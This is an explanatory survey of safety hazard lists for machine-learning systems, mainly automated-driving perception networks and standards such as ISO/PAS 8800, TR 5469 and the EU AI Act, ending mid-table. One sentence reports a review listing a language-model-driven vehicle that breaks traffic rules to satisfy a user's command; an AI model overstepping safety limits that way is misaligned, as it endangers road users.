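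Label errors are common even in widely used data. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the original pedestrian labels in KITTI, a well-known collection of driving images, were missing or inaccurate, based on new, high-quality labels. The researchers' semi-automatic method for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them, and they warn that using poor-quality annotations to correct a dataset can introduce more errors than it removes. The 18% figure does not separate random errors from systematic ones, so it is hard to tell how dangerous the errors are. The figure also depends on the checker's rules. Each label consists of a box around an object and a name for it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) distinguishes missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong names, and whether a box counts as misplaced or missing depends on how much overlap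 the checker requires.

Perfectly labelled data can still fail to represent the conditions of use. According to the description of this hazard, training data should match the distribution of real inputs and also include examples of rare situations. These two aims can conflict. If one pedestrian in 5,000 uses a wheelchair, a representative sample of 10,000 pedestrians contains about two wheelchair users. A network that misses both and finds everyone else detects 99.98% of the pedestrians. To train and test the network properly, the team has to collect far more pictures of wheelchair users than a representative sample would contain.

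### Misleading tests and overfitting

The entry on data splitting concerns teams that use their test set during development. This can happen unintentionally. Suppose the images are frames from videos taken at ten per second, and one woman takes eight seconds to cross the road, which gives 80 nearly identical pictures. If a program randomly assigns four-fifths of all frames to training, about 64 pictures of her go into the training set and 16 into the test set. The network can do well on those 16 by memorizing what she looks like. If the team had assigned whole drives to one set or the other, the test would have shown how the network handles people it has never seen.

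Overfitting is easiest to see in a small problem. An engineer measures a car's braking distance at ten speeds, with a small error each time, and wants a formula that predicts the distance at other speeds. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all ten points exactly, but it then reproduces the measurement errors and may swing wildly between the points. A straight line has the opposite problem, underfitting, because braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed. A second-degree polynomial has about the right flexibility.

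Developers can tell these cases apart by comparing a model's errors on the training data with its errors on the validation data. The ninth-degree polynomial has no error on the training data and probably a large error on the validation data, while the straight line does poorly on both. The comparison is useful only if the two sets are separate. If pictures of the same woman are in both, the errors will be low on both, and nobody will notice that the network has memorised her. One remedy for overfitting is regularization, which commonly adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss and so discourages extreme swings in the fitted curve.

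### Data drift and concept drift

A network might predict whether a person standing at the kerb is about to step into the road. In autumn, more people carry umbrellas, so the camera images differ from those used in training, which is data drift. Later, the city gives pedestrians priority on a particular street, and people who would once have waited now walk. The images may look the same, but the correct prediction has changed, which is concept drift.

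In mathematical terms, if x is the input and y the right answer, the probability of meeting the two together is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x).

Data drift changes p(x), how often each kind of input occurs, while concept drift changes p(y | x), how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. The list describes concept drift as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the model's output. This is not quite right, because it is the correct answer that changes, and without retraining a model usually still gives the same output for the same input.

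The two kinds of drift need different checks. A program can check for data drift without labels by comparing recent images with the training images, but it may raise false alarms because a network can handle umbrellas. Concept drift may not change the images, so the team has to find out what the pedestrians actually did. When retraining after data drift, the team can keep the old examples and add new ones, because the old ones are still correct, whereas after the change of priority, the old examples from that street would train the network to give the wrong answer.

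### Mistakes, properties and events in one list

The 24 entries are of different kinds. Poor model design choices are human mistakes, incorrect labels are a property of the data, and lack of robustness is a property of the trained model. Data poisoning is an attack, and drift happens in the outside world.

One entry can also cause another. Suppose a developer does not realise that the images come from only a few videos (hazard 8), splits the frames at random (15), and chooses a model that is far too large (16). The model memorises the videos (17) and fails when the light changes slightly (20), but the test set does not show this because its frames come from the same videos. The paper defines an AI hazard as an underlying cause, but the last two of these five entries look more like effects here.

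This makes the number of open hazards a poor measure of how much is wrong, and it lets a team close an entry without removing its cause. The developer in the example could retrain the model on artificially brightened and darkened frames until it passes a robustness test. That would close hazard 20, but the frames would still be split at random and the test scores would still overstate the model's performance. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related weakness in a later list they drew from the EU AI Act. The list places general and specific entries side by side without showing how they are related.

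Some hazard lists can avoid overlap. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presents hazard categories, intended to be mutually exclusive, for testing language models. Testers can sort these hazards, such as a model giving unsafe advice, by subject. Root causes, however, form chains in which one cause leads to another, so any list that includes several causes from the same chain will overlap.

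Listing several links in the causal chain gives the team more than one chance to notice a problem. A colleague who reviews the splitting decision could catch the mistake before training begins. If the colleague misses it, a robustness test on images from new drives might still expose the failure before anyone knows the cause. A list restricted to mistakes would not cover one that nobody had thought of, but measuring the finished model can still reveal its effects. For a checklist, this seems worth the untidiness, provided that the hazard log records which entries caused which.

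The mode tags are harder to defend. Incorrect labels are tagged technical, which implies numerical checks. But when Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues worked through this hazard for the train, one of their three goals was a sound labelling process, with written guidelines and a knowledge test for annotators. Lack of robustness is also tagged technical, but they dealt with deliberate attacks on the train's camera images by arguing in writing that such attacks were very unlikely. The mode seems to fit individual checks better than hazards. The missing wheelchair users are also hard to classify, because they fit both insufficient data representation, which is technical, and discriminative data bias, which is socio-technical. A team that chooses the first heading might use a numerical threshold to settle a question it would have debated under the second.

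The level tags raise similar doubts. Incorrect labels are tagged as a system-level hazard, which makes them mainly the AI developer's responsibility, but railway engineers have to decide whether "track" means the rails or the whole structure.

Teams should be especially careful when using the stage tags to decide which entries to read. Data drift is tagged only for monitoring, although Schnitzer and colleagues recommend preparing for it during development. The ODD entry is not tagged for modelling, yet the train's robustness checks, which belong to that stage, took their conditions from the ODD. The list has only 24 entries, so reading all of it at every stage takes little extra time. Schnitzer and colleagues also report no check of whether other people would choose the same tags, whereas in the later work on the EU AI Act, four raters independently classified the legal requirements and measured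 their agreement.

### Later versions and generative AI

In 2024, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues used the list again under the name "AI safety concerns" and described it as an expansion of the earlier list by Willers and colleagues. Their recommended table for recording concerns keeps the life-cycle stage but drops mode and level, and it has columns for the affected component, the requirement to meet, and the measures to apply. A concern that affects several components or stages gets several rows. This removes some of the difficulty with the tags, because each row can have its own kind of check. They also tell teams to add new concerns as they discover them. In 2026, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as the "AI Hazard List" and left a formal comparison between it and the EU AI Act to future work.

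Two of the original authors, Zillner and Schnitzer, have since turned to generative AI. With a colleague, Scepanski, they wrote a conference chapter on managing its risks, published in 2026. According to ESWC's *Keynotes Announcement* for its 2025 conference on semantic technologies, Zillner leads the design of a risk management process for generative AI that Siemens was then introducing for its industrial products.

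Extending the 2023 list of 24 hazards to generative AI would require adding more hazards from misuse and attacks and redefining some existing entries. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, lists 28 risks, of which nine arise in proper use, seven from misuse and twelve from attacks. In the 2023 list, only data poisoning is by definition an attack, and misuse appears only as a possible result of poor transparency. Entries about labelling would need a new meaning because a model that learns to write by predicting the next word in existing text needs no annotators for that training; the next word is already in the text. The nearest equivalent to a wrong label is a false statement in that text.

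## Lists of neural-network weaknesses from automated driving

One of the main sources for Schnitzer and colleagues' list was a 2020 paper by Willers and colleagues, four engineers at Bosch. They studied the narrower problem of what stood in the way of using deep neural networks for perception, the part of a car's software that finds people, vehicles and lanes in sensor data. The paper lists nine safety concerns, which Bosch later expanded to fourteen. Engineers at Valeo and Volkswagen also published a list of five weaknesses in 2020.

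### The nine safety concerns of 2020

The nine concerns are data that do not represent the real world, changes in the world over time, behaviour that nobody can explain, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, unreliable confidence information, brittleness, poor separation of training and test data, dependence on the quality of labels, and performance measures that do not account for safety.

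Willers and colleagues count two kinds of problem as safety concerns. Some directly cause a functional insufficiency. For example, a network whose training data contain no rain then misses people in the rain. Others are black-box characteristics that make safety hard to assess. Engineers who cannot tell how a network reaches its outputs, for instance, will struggle to draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes.

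The paper matches the nine concerns with ten remedies. One remedy, getting the network to output reliable confidence information, is listed for five concerns, more than any other remedy. If the confidence drops whenever the network is likely to be wrong, the car can give more weight to another sensor, make an emergency manoeuvre or hand control to the driver.

Unreliable confidence is one of the nine concerns. A typical classifier divides 100% confidence among a fixed set of categories, even when the object in front of the car belongs to none of them. Such networks tend to be overconfident, and many common designs can report arbitrarily high confidence for inputs far from the training data, where the car most needs a warning. A team that fails to solve this problem also can't rely on confidence scores as a remedy for four other concerns: unrepresentative data, change over time, rare situations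 and brittleness.

Checking the confidence values is also difficult. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence for 1,000 detections and only 700 are correct, a gap of 20 percentage points. Engineers usually group the predictions by confidence and report the average or largest gap. Willers and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the number of groups. Many of their other remedies also involve settings with no single correct value, and Willers and colleagues do not say when a team has done enough to address a concern.

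### Five insufficiencies and their causes

The engineers at Valeo and Volkswagen, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, listed properties that deep neural networks (DNNs) lack when engineers use them for highly automated driving (HAD):

- Generalization: accuracy falls when inputs differ from the training data. A network trained on European-looking cities would do worse in Asia, and a new camera lens or mounting angle can also lower accuracy.
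- Robustness: disturbances such as dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens lower performance, and barely visible adversarial patterns can change the output completely.
- Explainability: nobody can establish rigorously which features of an image led to an output.
- Plausibility: the network reports things that cannot be true, such as a pedestrian of an impossible size or in a physically impossible place.
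- Efficiency: the network needs memory and computing time, which are scarce in a car that runs many functions. There may be no room left for a second network as a backup.

Sämann and colleagues claim that these five categories cover the insufficiencies comprehensively because they deal with a network's input, inner workings, output and hardware needs. Organizing the categories this way makes the scheme orderly but does not prove that it is complete.

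Sämann and colleagues treat an unbalanced data set as a cause, so it is not among the five weaknesses. They divide causes into inherited and acquired ones, a division modelled on the nature-nurture debate. Inherited causes lie in the principles on which all current networks work. Acquired causes arise in development, when a team specifies the ODD and the data, chooses a network structure, trains the network and adjusts it afterwards. They expected little short-term progress on the inherited causes, so they accepted those and looked for remedies elsewhere.

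The same weakness can have causes of both kinds. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), which reuses the five categories, gives two examples. A network may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks because of the shape of the boundaries it forms between classes, even if its developers trained it well. A network may also be hard to explain because its developers documented it badly, or because it relies on statistical patterns rather than causal reasoning.

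The distinction matters when a team is deciding whether to keep collecting data. If a detector misses people in fog because the training set contains few foggy images, adding more foggy images should help. If stickers can still fool the detector after extensive training, the team may do better to add a different kind of sensor. The team will probably find it hard to tell which situation it is in until it has tried to fix the acquired causes.

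### From nine concerns to fourteen

Others in the industry adapted the Bosch list. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a slide presentation from the car supplier Continental, lists twelve concerns. It keeps the substance of Bosch's nine, lists inadequate specification of the ODD separately, and adds implausible outputs and inefficient algorithms, both of which Sämann and colleagues had already listed.

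Bosch's own revision followed in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2024. Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original list, used engineers' feedback to revise it into fourteen concerns grouped by source.

| Group | Safety concern | What it means | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Nobody can describe the operating conditions in every detail | Split from the concern about unrepresentative data |
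| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | The data miss parts of those conditions | Split from the same concern |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | The world or the sensors change after training | Kept |
| Data and data sets | Leakage in the development cycle | Test data influence development | Kept |
| Data and data sets | Insufficient labelling quality | Labels are wrong or imprecise | Kept |
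| Data and data sets | Susceptibility to data biases | Imbalances in the data give the network unwanted properties | Split from the concern about unrepresentative data |
| Data and data sets | Domain mismatch | Development data come from different sensors, places or processing | Split from the same concern |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Choices made in training have side effects | New |
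| Network characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | The network's confidence is hard to estimate | Extended |
| Network characteristics | Brittleness | Small changes to the input alter the output greatly | Kept |
| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Nobody can follow how the network reaches an output | Kept |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What people want, what they write down and what the network does differ | New |
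| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Performance measures ignore how dangerous each error is | Extended |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Tests contain too few rare cases to show what the network does | Kept |

Abrecht and colleagues split one of the nine concerns into four, added two new ones, and kept the other eight. They split the broad concern about unrepresentative data, which was useful because the problems it covered need different corrections. For example, a detector may work badly in snow because nobody could describe every form a snowy street can take, or because the team specified snow but collected too few pictures of it. The pictures may also contain hardly any pedestrians, since few people walk in bad weather, or come from a simulator whose snow differs from what the car's camera records.

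The two additions concern training and intentions. The 2020 list treated the training process as a black box, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that training choices can have harmful side effects. For example, training a network to resist adversarial attacks may make it less robust to some other disturbances. The entry on misalignment covers how data and training never fully specify what a network will do. Two networks can have the same test score and quite different weaknesses, so a team cannot tell from the score which one is safer.

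Abrecht and colleagues accept that some entries overlap. One drift-detection program may catch both a shift over time and a domain mismatch. They list the two separately because a team can choose its cameras but cannot control changes in the outside world. For example, when electric scooters appeared, many data sets contained none, and a detector trained on such data would generally label their riders as pedestrians.

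They also considered a separate entry for efficiency but decided against it. They treat lateness as one more property to measure, since a late output can have the same effect as a wrong one. This is consistent, but someone who uses the fourteen headings as a checklist could easily forget computing time. Schwalbe's separate entry seems safer for a checklist.

The groups are meant to help companies assign the work. Open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated vehicle, so system and test engineers will recognise them, whereas the other two groups are specific to deep learning. Abrecht and colleagues do not report a trial of whether teams find more problems this way, but they name ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, among the documents inspired by their idea of safety concerns.

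### Why the revised list leaves out solutions

Willers and colleagues discussed problems and remedies together, but the revision is almost entirely about problems. Separating them makes the list easier to reuse across projects, and it also makes sense because problems and remedies do not match one to one. For example, combining several sensors can help counter adversarial attacks, reduce flickering detections between video frames, and estimate uncertainty. A list organised by remedy would put these three problems under one heading, and a team that had installed a second sensor might consider them all solved.

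The 2020 paper describes three families of defence against adversarial attacks that looked good at first but that other researchers soon broke. Only two approaches then had some acceptance among researchers. This history is another argument for the separation, though the paper does not use it that way. The entry on brittleness did not change in the revision, whereas a list of recommended defences from the same years would have needed constant correction.

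Abrecht and colleagues limit their list to perception networks that learn from labelled data or automatically generated labels. They exclude end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data into driving decisions, and assume that people use the car as intended. Newer designs fall outside these limits. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) reviews the use of large general-purpose models, including language models, in cars. Its table of root causes and consequences includes inadequate safety testing during training to follow instructions, and a vehicle that breaks traffic rules to satisfy a user's command. Abrecht and colleagues' fourteen concerns have no obvious place for this problem, since a perception network such as a pedestrian detector takes no commands.

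### How average error hides rare, severe cases

Training, like evaluation, can be safety-agnostic. It normally minimises the average loss over all examples, and standard loss functions weight each example equally. Safety engineers, however, commonly calculate risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Abrecht and colleagues observe that training data already reflect exposure, because common situations appear more often, but that developers have to add severity themselves.

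They give the example that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Suppose developers compare two networks on a data set of 9,900 buses and trucks and 100 people. The invented figures below give each network's loss, first with every mistake counted as 1 and then with each missed person given a weight of 1,000.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Buses and trucks confused | 100 of 9,900 | 295 of 9,900 |
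| People mistaken for road | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Average loss, equal weights | 150 / 10,000 = 0.015 | 300 / 10,000 = 0.03 |
| Average loss, weighted by severity | 50,100 / 10,000 = 5.01 | 5,295 / 10,000 = 0.53 |

With equal weights, A looks twice as good as B, although it misses half the people. With severity weights, B's loss is about a tenth of A's. In general, if L is the loss on example i, s its severity and N the number of examples, the developers replace

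(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ with (1/N) × Σ sᵢLᵢ.

The weight of 1,000 is arbitrary, but B ranks as safer with any weight above about 4.3. A team may therefore be able to agree on which network is safer without agreeing on how much worse one mistake is than another.

Developers can get a similar effect by showing the network the severe cases more often. With either method, if 100 pictures of people count as much as 100,000 ordinary ones, the network may memorise those 100 people. Willers and colleagues warn against adding rare scenarios to the test set that measures general performance, because it would no longer have the same mix of situations as real driving. A separate test set avoids this, but engineers can't easily predict which situations will be unusual for a network. It processes pixels, so a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unlike anything in the training data.

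Common measures can make a network look either more or less safe than it is. Willers and colleagues conclude from their example of the pedestrian 500 metres away that these measures inevitably make a network look less safe, but that is too strong. Network A shows that an average can make a dangerous network look good, and Abrecht and colleagues add that a test set full of large, fully visible objects can do the same.

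### The five insufficiencies in a safety and security analysis

Pavlitska and colleagues applied two established procedures to a camera-based perception system to find out what risks the five insufficiencies create for a car. They used hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

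In a HARA, analysts work out how a function could malfunction and what hazardous events could follow. They rate each event by the severity of possible injuries, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) and controllability (how well people could still prevent harm). These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Analysts then write a safety goal for the event.

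A TARA starts with the assets an attacker might compromise. Pavlitska and colleagues considered the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs to be the relevant ones. For each threat, they rated the attack's impact and feasibility, derived a risk level and chose a treatment. The table below gives the hazards and goals from their safety analysis and the risk levels from their security analysis.

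| Insufficiency | Hazard | Safety goal | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car collides with an object it failed to detect in unfamiliar conditions | Detect objects reliably in varied and unfamiliar scenes | High |
| Efficiency | Perception is too slow for the car to brake or steer in time | Deliver perception results within critical deadlines | Medium or low, depending on the asset |
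| Explainability | Failure modes stay hidden because nobody can validate or debug the model | Make perception failures traceable | Medium |
| Plausibility | False obstacles and similar outputs trigger wrong manoeuvres | Check outputs for plausibility | Medium |
| Robustness | Manipulated inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | Withstand manipulation of the inputs or surroundings | High |

One complete row from their security table shows how they reached these levels. It concerns an unfamiliar object.

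| Column | Original entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | G | Lack of generalization |
| Affected asset | DNN behavior | What the network does with its input |
| Threat scenario | Unseen object causes model failure | An attacker could put such an object in front of the car |
| Impact | High: crash hazard | The consequences could be serious |
| Feasibility | Medium: rare input | How practicable the attack is |
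| Risk level | High | The result of the two ratings |
| Risk treatment decision | Risk reduction: data augmentation, OOD detection | Vary the training images, and detect inputs unlike the training data ("out of distribution") |

The reason given for the feasibility rating, that strange objects rarely appear on the road, does not justify it. Rarity matters for accidents, but an attacker can build a strange object and put it wherever they like. The rating may still be right, since the attacker has to find an object that fools the network and get it in front of a car.

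The controllability ratings are also based on different kinds of car. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the robustness hazard C3, the worst class, because a Level 4 car does not rely on a driver to take over. They rate the plausibility hazard C2 because a driver might regain control, which assumes an attentive driver. In a Level 4 car, the false obstacle would presumably be C3 too, so the ratings differ at least partly because of the choice of car.

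Another difficulty is that a collision with a person is equally severe whether the car failed to brake because the person's clothing was unfamiliar, the computer was slow or somebody had attached a sticker to a signpost. An ordinary HARA would treat these as three causes of one hazardous event, with one rating for each driving situation. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions, so ISO 21448 is a better fit for a network that misses an unfamiliar object while working as built.

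Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or an expert panel to check them. The study is most useful for showing that an abstract weakness can be described in the format car-safety and security engineers already use, but its ranking of the five weaknesses is much less certain.

### Whether a lack of explainability is a hazard

Pavlitska and colleagues list hidden failure modes as the hazard resulting from a lack of explainability. They rate the hazard's controllability C3 because the driver would be unaware of the malfunction. But they also write that a lack of explainability is "not directly hazardous", which fits the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard better than their listing does.

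If two teams build cars with identical networks, and only one team has a tool that perfectly explains the network's outputs, the cars will still behave identically on any given road as long as neither team changes its network. Lacking the tool makes it harder for the other team to find malfunctions that both cars share, but it does not cause those malfunctions.

Sämann and colleagues describe how this could happen with a heatmap, an image that highlights the areas that most influenced a network's output. It might show that a detector relies on only part of a pedestrian's body. If that part is the legs, the detector could miss someone standing behind a parked car. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for that person, and developers could use the heatmap to find the cause before release.

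The 2020 definition of a safety concern allowed for this, because it included characteristics that make safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues define a concern more narrowly, as a source of a functional insufficiency. They still list incomprehensibility, on the grounds that it limits the safety argument, although it fits their definition poorly. Leakage of test data raises a similar problem, since it mainly makes a network look better than it is.

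These entries still belong on a checklist, but giving them their own integrity level makes little sense. A team could instead record them in the hazard log as reasons to trust its other ratings less, and ask for stronger evidence from road tests or an independent sensor. The exception is when explanations are part of the product. If a remote operator relies on the network's explanation to decide whether to stop the car, a malfunction that produces a wrong explanation can lead directly to a collision and belongs in the HARA like any other malfunction.

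## Hazard lists in standards and law

The 24-entry list and Bosch's fourteen safety concerns come from research papers, so nobody has to use them. Standards bodies and legislators have also produced lists, though they usually use the terms "risk factors" or "risk sources" rather than "hazards". Most of these lists are voluntary too, and several that might have more authority are unfinished.

### What makes a list binding

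ISO and IEC technical reports only give information. Their technical specifications and publicly available specifications (PAS) can contain requirements, but a company has to meet them only if it claims to follow the document, or if a contract or law obliges it to.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, high-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. Providers can show they meet a requirement by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it complies with the law.

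The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has been working on a risk management standard and a checklist of AI risks. For now, providers cannot gain a presumption of conformity by working through an official European list of risk sources.

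### Risk factors for AI in safety functions

A safety function protects people from a particular hazardous event. For example, a camera system can stop a saw when a hand comes near the blade. If the camera's neural network has a weakness, the saw may work normally for months, and the weakness may only become apparent when someone needs the protection.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, is a technical report on using AI to perform safety functions in any industry. It also covers conventional protection for equipment that an AI system controls, and the use of AI to design safety functions. ISO/IEC notes that established safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

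Clause 8 of TR 5469 discusses risk factors under the headings below. The examples are invented and apply the headings to the saw.

| Heading in TR 5469 | Example |
|---|---|
| Level of automation and control | Nobody can step in when the camera system misses a hand |
| Degree of transparency and explainability | Engineers cannot tell why the network ignored a gloved hand |
| Complexity of the environment and vague specifications | Nobody specified what should happen when a hand holds a push stick |
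| Environmental changes | The workshop installs new lamps |
| Learning from environment | The network keeps learning in use and comes to treat hands near the blade as normal |
| Resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs | A worker wears a patterned glove to stop the saw from switching off |
| AI hardware issues | An overheated processor delivers its result too late |
| Maturity of the technology | The supplier has chosen a new type of model with no record in safety work |

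None of these headings concerns wrong labels. TR 5469 covers data preparation in a later clause, as part of verification, so a team that used only clause 8 as its checklist could easily skip the data. The introduction warns that a model that keeps learning in use can adapt to common situations and start to miss rare but critical ones. Its behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety.

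A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow TR 5469. TR 5469 describes risk factors, while Part 1 of the series sets requirements on them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, also covers in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Companies that want to claim conformity therefore have to wait, but they can already use TR 5469 as a checklist.

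### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, mostly because of how the car standards use the word "hazard". In those standards, a hazard belongs to the whole vehicle, and engineers look for it with the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with what can go wrong inside the AI system, so it covers much of what Schnitzer and colleagues call AI hazards. It has a section on classes of root causes, another on the safety analysis of datasets, and an annex with a worked example of STPA.

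ISO/PAS 8800 also extends the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), a paper on tools for explaining AI outputs, quotes the new version. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which causes an AI error that can then spread through the AI system. This model covers both ordinary faults and weaknesses in components that work as built, while the two older standards treat them separately. A later clause of ISO/PAS 8800 requires the safety analysis to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies.

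*Output Type Before Quality* argues that popular explanation tools give the wrong kind of evidence for this analysis. One such tool, TreeSHAP, ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output. For a model that predicts road users' paths, the top-ranked item was a measure of how severely the input had been disturbed. The ranking is useful, but it does not show which condition activated which weakness, or how the error spread. The paper scores causal methods 62% higher for hazard identification than the best of the other methods. That figure comes from the paper's own scoring scheme, illustrated by a pilot on a single system, so it is weak evidence of how many more hazards a team would find.

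*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that under ISO/PAS 8800, insufficiencies found while vehicles are on the road should inform the safety requirements. A carmaker's list of weaknesses should therefore keep growing after release.

ISO lists the specification as "to be revised". A register of new projects from ISO (2026) includes proposals from February for two successor parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements.

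### Risk to the company and risk to other people

ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document on AI risk management, has an annex of risk sources for organisations in any sector. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, explains that ISO/IEC 23894 and the related management standard ISO/IEC 42001 treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. This effect can be good or bad. Safety engineering instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as do ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the AI Act.

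The two definitions can lead to different findings. Suppose an app keeps users engaged for hours and earns its maker a good profit. A team that considers only company objectives may record a success, while a team concerned with harm would ask whether some users have become addicted. Leone de Castris uses addiction as an example of harm that companies focused on internal risks could overlook. TR 5469 includes both definitions but uses only the safety one.

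Leone de Castris combined the two ISO/IEC documents with American and Chinese frameworks in a table of risk sources and resulting hazards. The table separates a technical layer (data, model, and other hardware and software) from an application layer, whose sources include the system's capabilities and autonomy, a complex and changing environment, human oversight, misuse and social context. Since the table merges the frameworks, it does not show which entries came from ISO/IEC 23894.

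The table also adds to the confusion over the word "hazard". Its hazards range from inaccurate outputs to damage to property, which is harm under Guide 51. A team that copied the table into a hazard log would have to sort the entries again before it could trace a cause to an injury. Leone de Castris calls the mapping tentative and incomplete.

Medical-device makers have more specific guidance in BS/AAMI 34971, which BSI and the American association AAMI published in 2023. It covers how to apply ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. Makers still follow ISO 14971, which requires them to trace how a hazard could lead to harm. ISO has been preparing an international counterpart to the guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2.

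### Extracting risk sources from the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties without listing the dangers behind them. In September 2026, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues published an attempt to infer those dangers from the text. Their method treats the opposite of what a duty requires as a source of risk. For example, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, so the risk sources include irrelevant, incomplete and erroneous data.

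They first had to decide what counts as one requirement. They split the articles into their smallest numbered units, then split these again wherever a passage contained more than one "shall", "must" or "may". This produced 111 candidates, which they reduced in four steps:

- They removed four candidates from Article 8, which only tells providers to comply with the articles that follow, leaving 107.
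- They removed seven that used "may" and so gave permission instead of imposing a duty, leaving 100.
- They removed six addressed to the European Commission or other bodies, or concerned with parts of the Act itself, leaving 94.
- They removed seven that only introduced a list of duties, leaving 87.

Four raters then sorted the 87 requirements into three categories, based on whether they address a risk source specific to AI, require a process, or require documentation. Raters could add a second category where one was not enough, and they rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high.

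The final category came from a weighted vote. For each category c, the score is

score(c) = Σ wⱼ × rⱼ,

where rⱼ is 1 if rater j chose the category and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is 0.33, 0.66 or 1.00 for low, medium or high confidence. The highest score wins. The paper gives no worked example, so the votes below are invented.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | AI risk score | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
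| First requirement | AI risk, high | AI risk, medium | Process, medium | Process, low | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| Second requirement | Process, high | AI risk, low | AI risk, low | AI risk, low | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the first case, using the weights to break a two-to-two tie is sensible. In the second, one confident rater outweighs three hesitant ones by a hundredth of a point, only because 0.33 is slightly less than a third. With exact thirds, the scores would be equal and the raters would have to settle the matter by discussion, as they did with ties. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues do not report how often the weights changed a result.

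### How far the raters agreed

The usual measure of agreement among several raters is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is how often two raters agree on average, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the main category of each requirement, kappa was 0.69. If the raters used the categories in roughly the proportions of the final result (31%, 46% and 23%), two of them would agree by chance on about 36% of the requirements (0.31² + 0.46² + 0.23²). A kappa of 0.69 then corresponds to actual agreement on about 80%.

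Raters agreed least on whether a requirement concerns an AI risk, the question that matters most for the list. Kappa for that question was 0.61, exactly the threshold the researchers had set for substantial agreement. For one pair of raters, a similar measure of agreement between two people was only 0.46.

Even these figures may somewhat overstate how well the raters agreed, because the 87 requirements they classified included 21 they had already practised on. During practice, they discussed their differences and revised the instructions until they agreed well enough.

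All four raters also came from the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI engineering and research. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows only that people can apply the instructions consistently. A lawyer might consistently read the same sentences differently. They recommend repeating the exercise with legal experts and people from other institutions.

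### Forty risk sources, and why they are a minimum

Of the 87 requirements, 27 address AI-specific risk sources, 40 require processes and 20 require documentation.

| Article | Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10. Data and data governance | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11. Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12. Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
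| 13. Transparency and information | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14. Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
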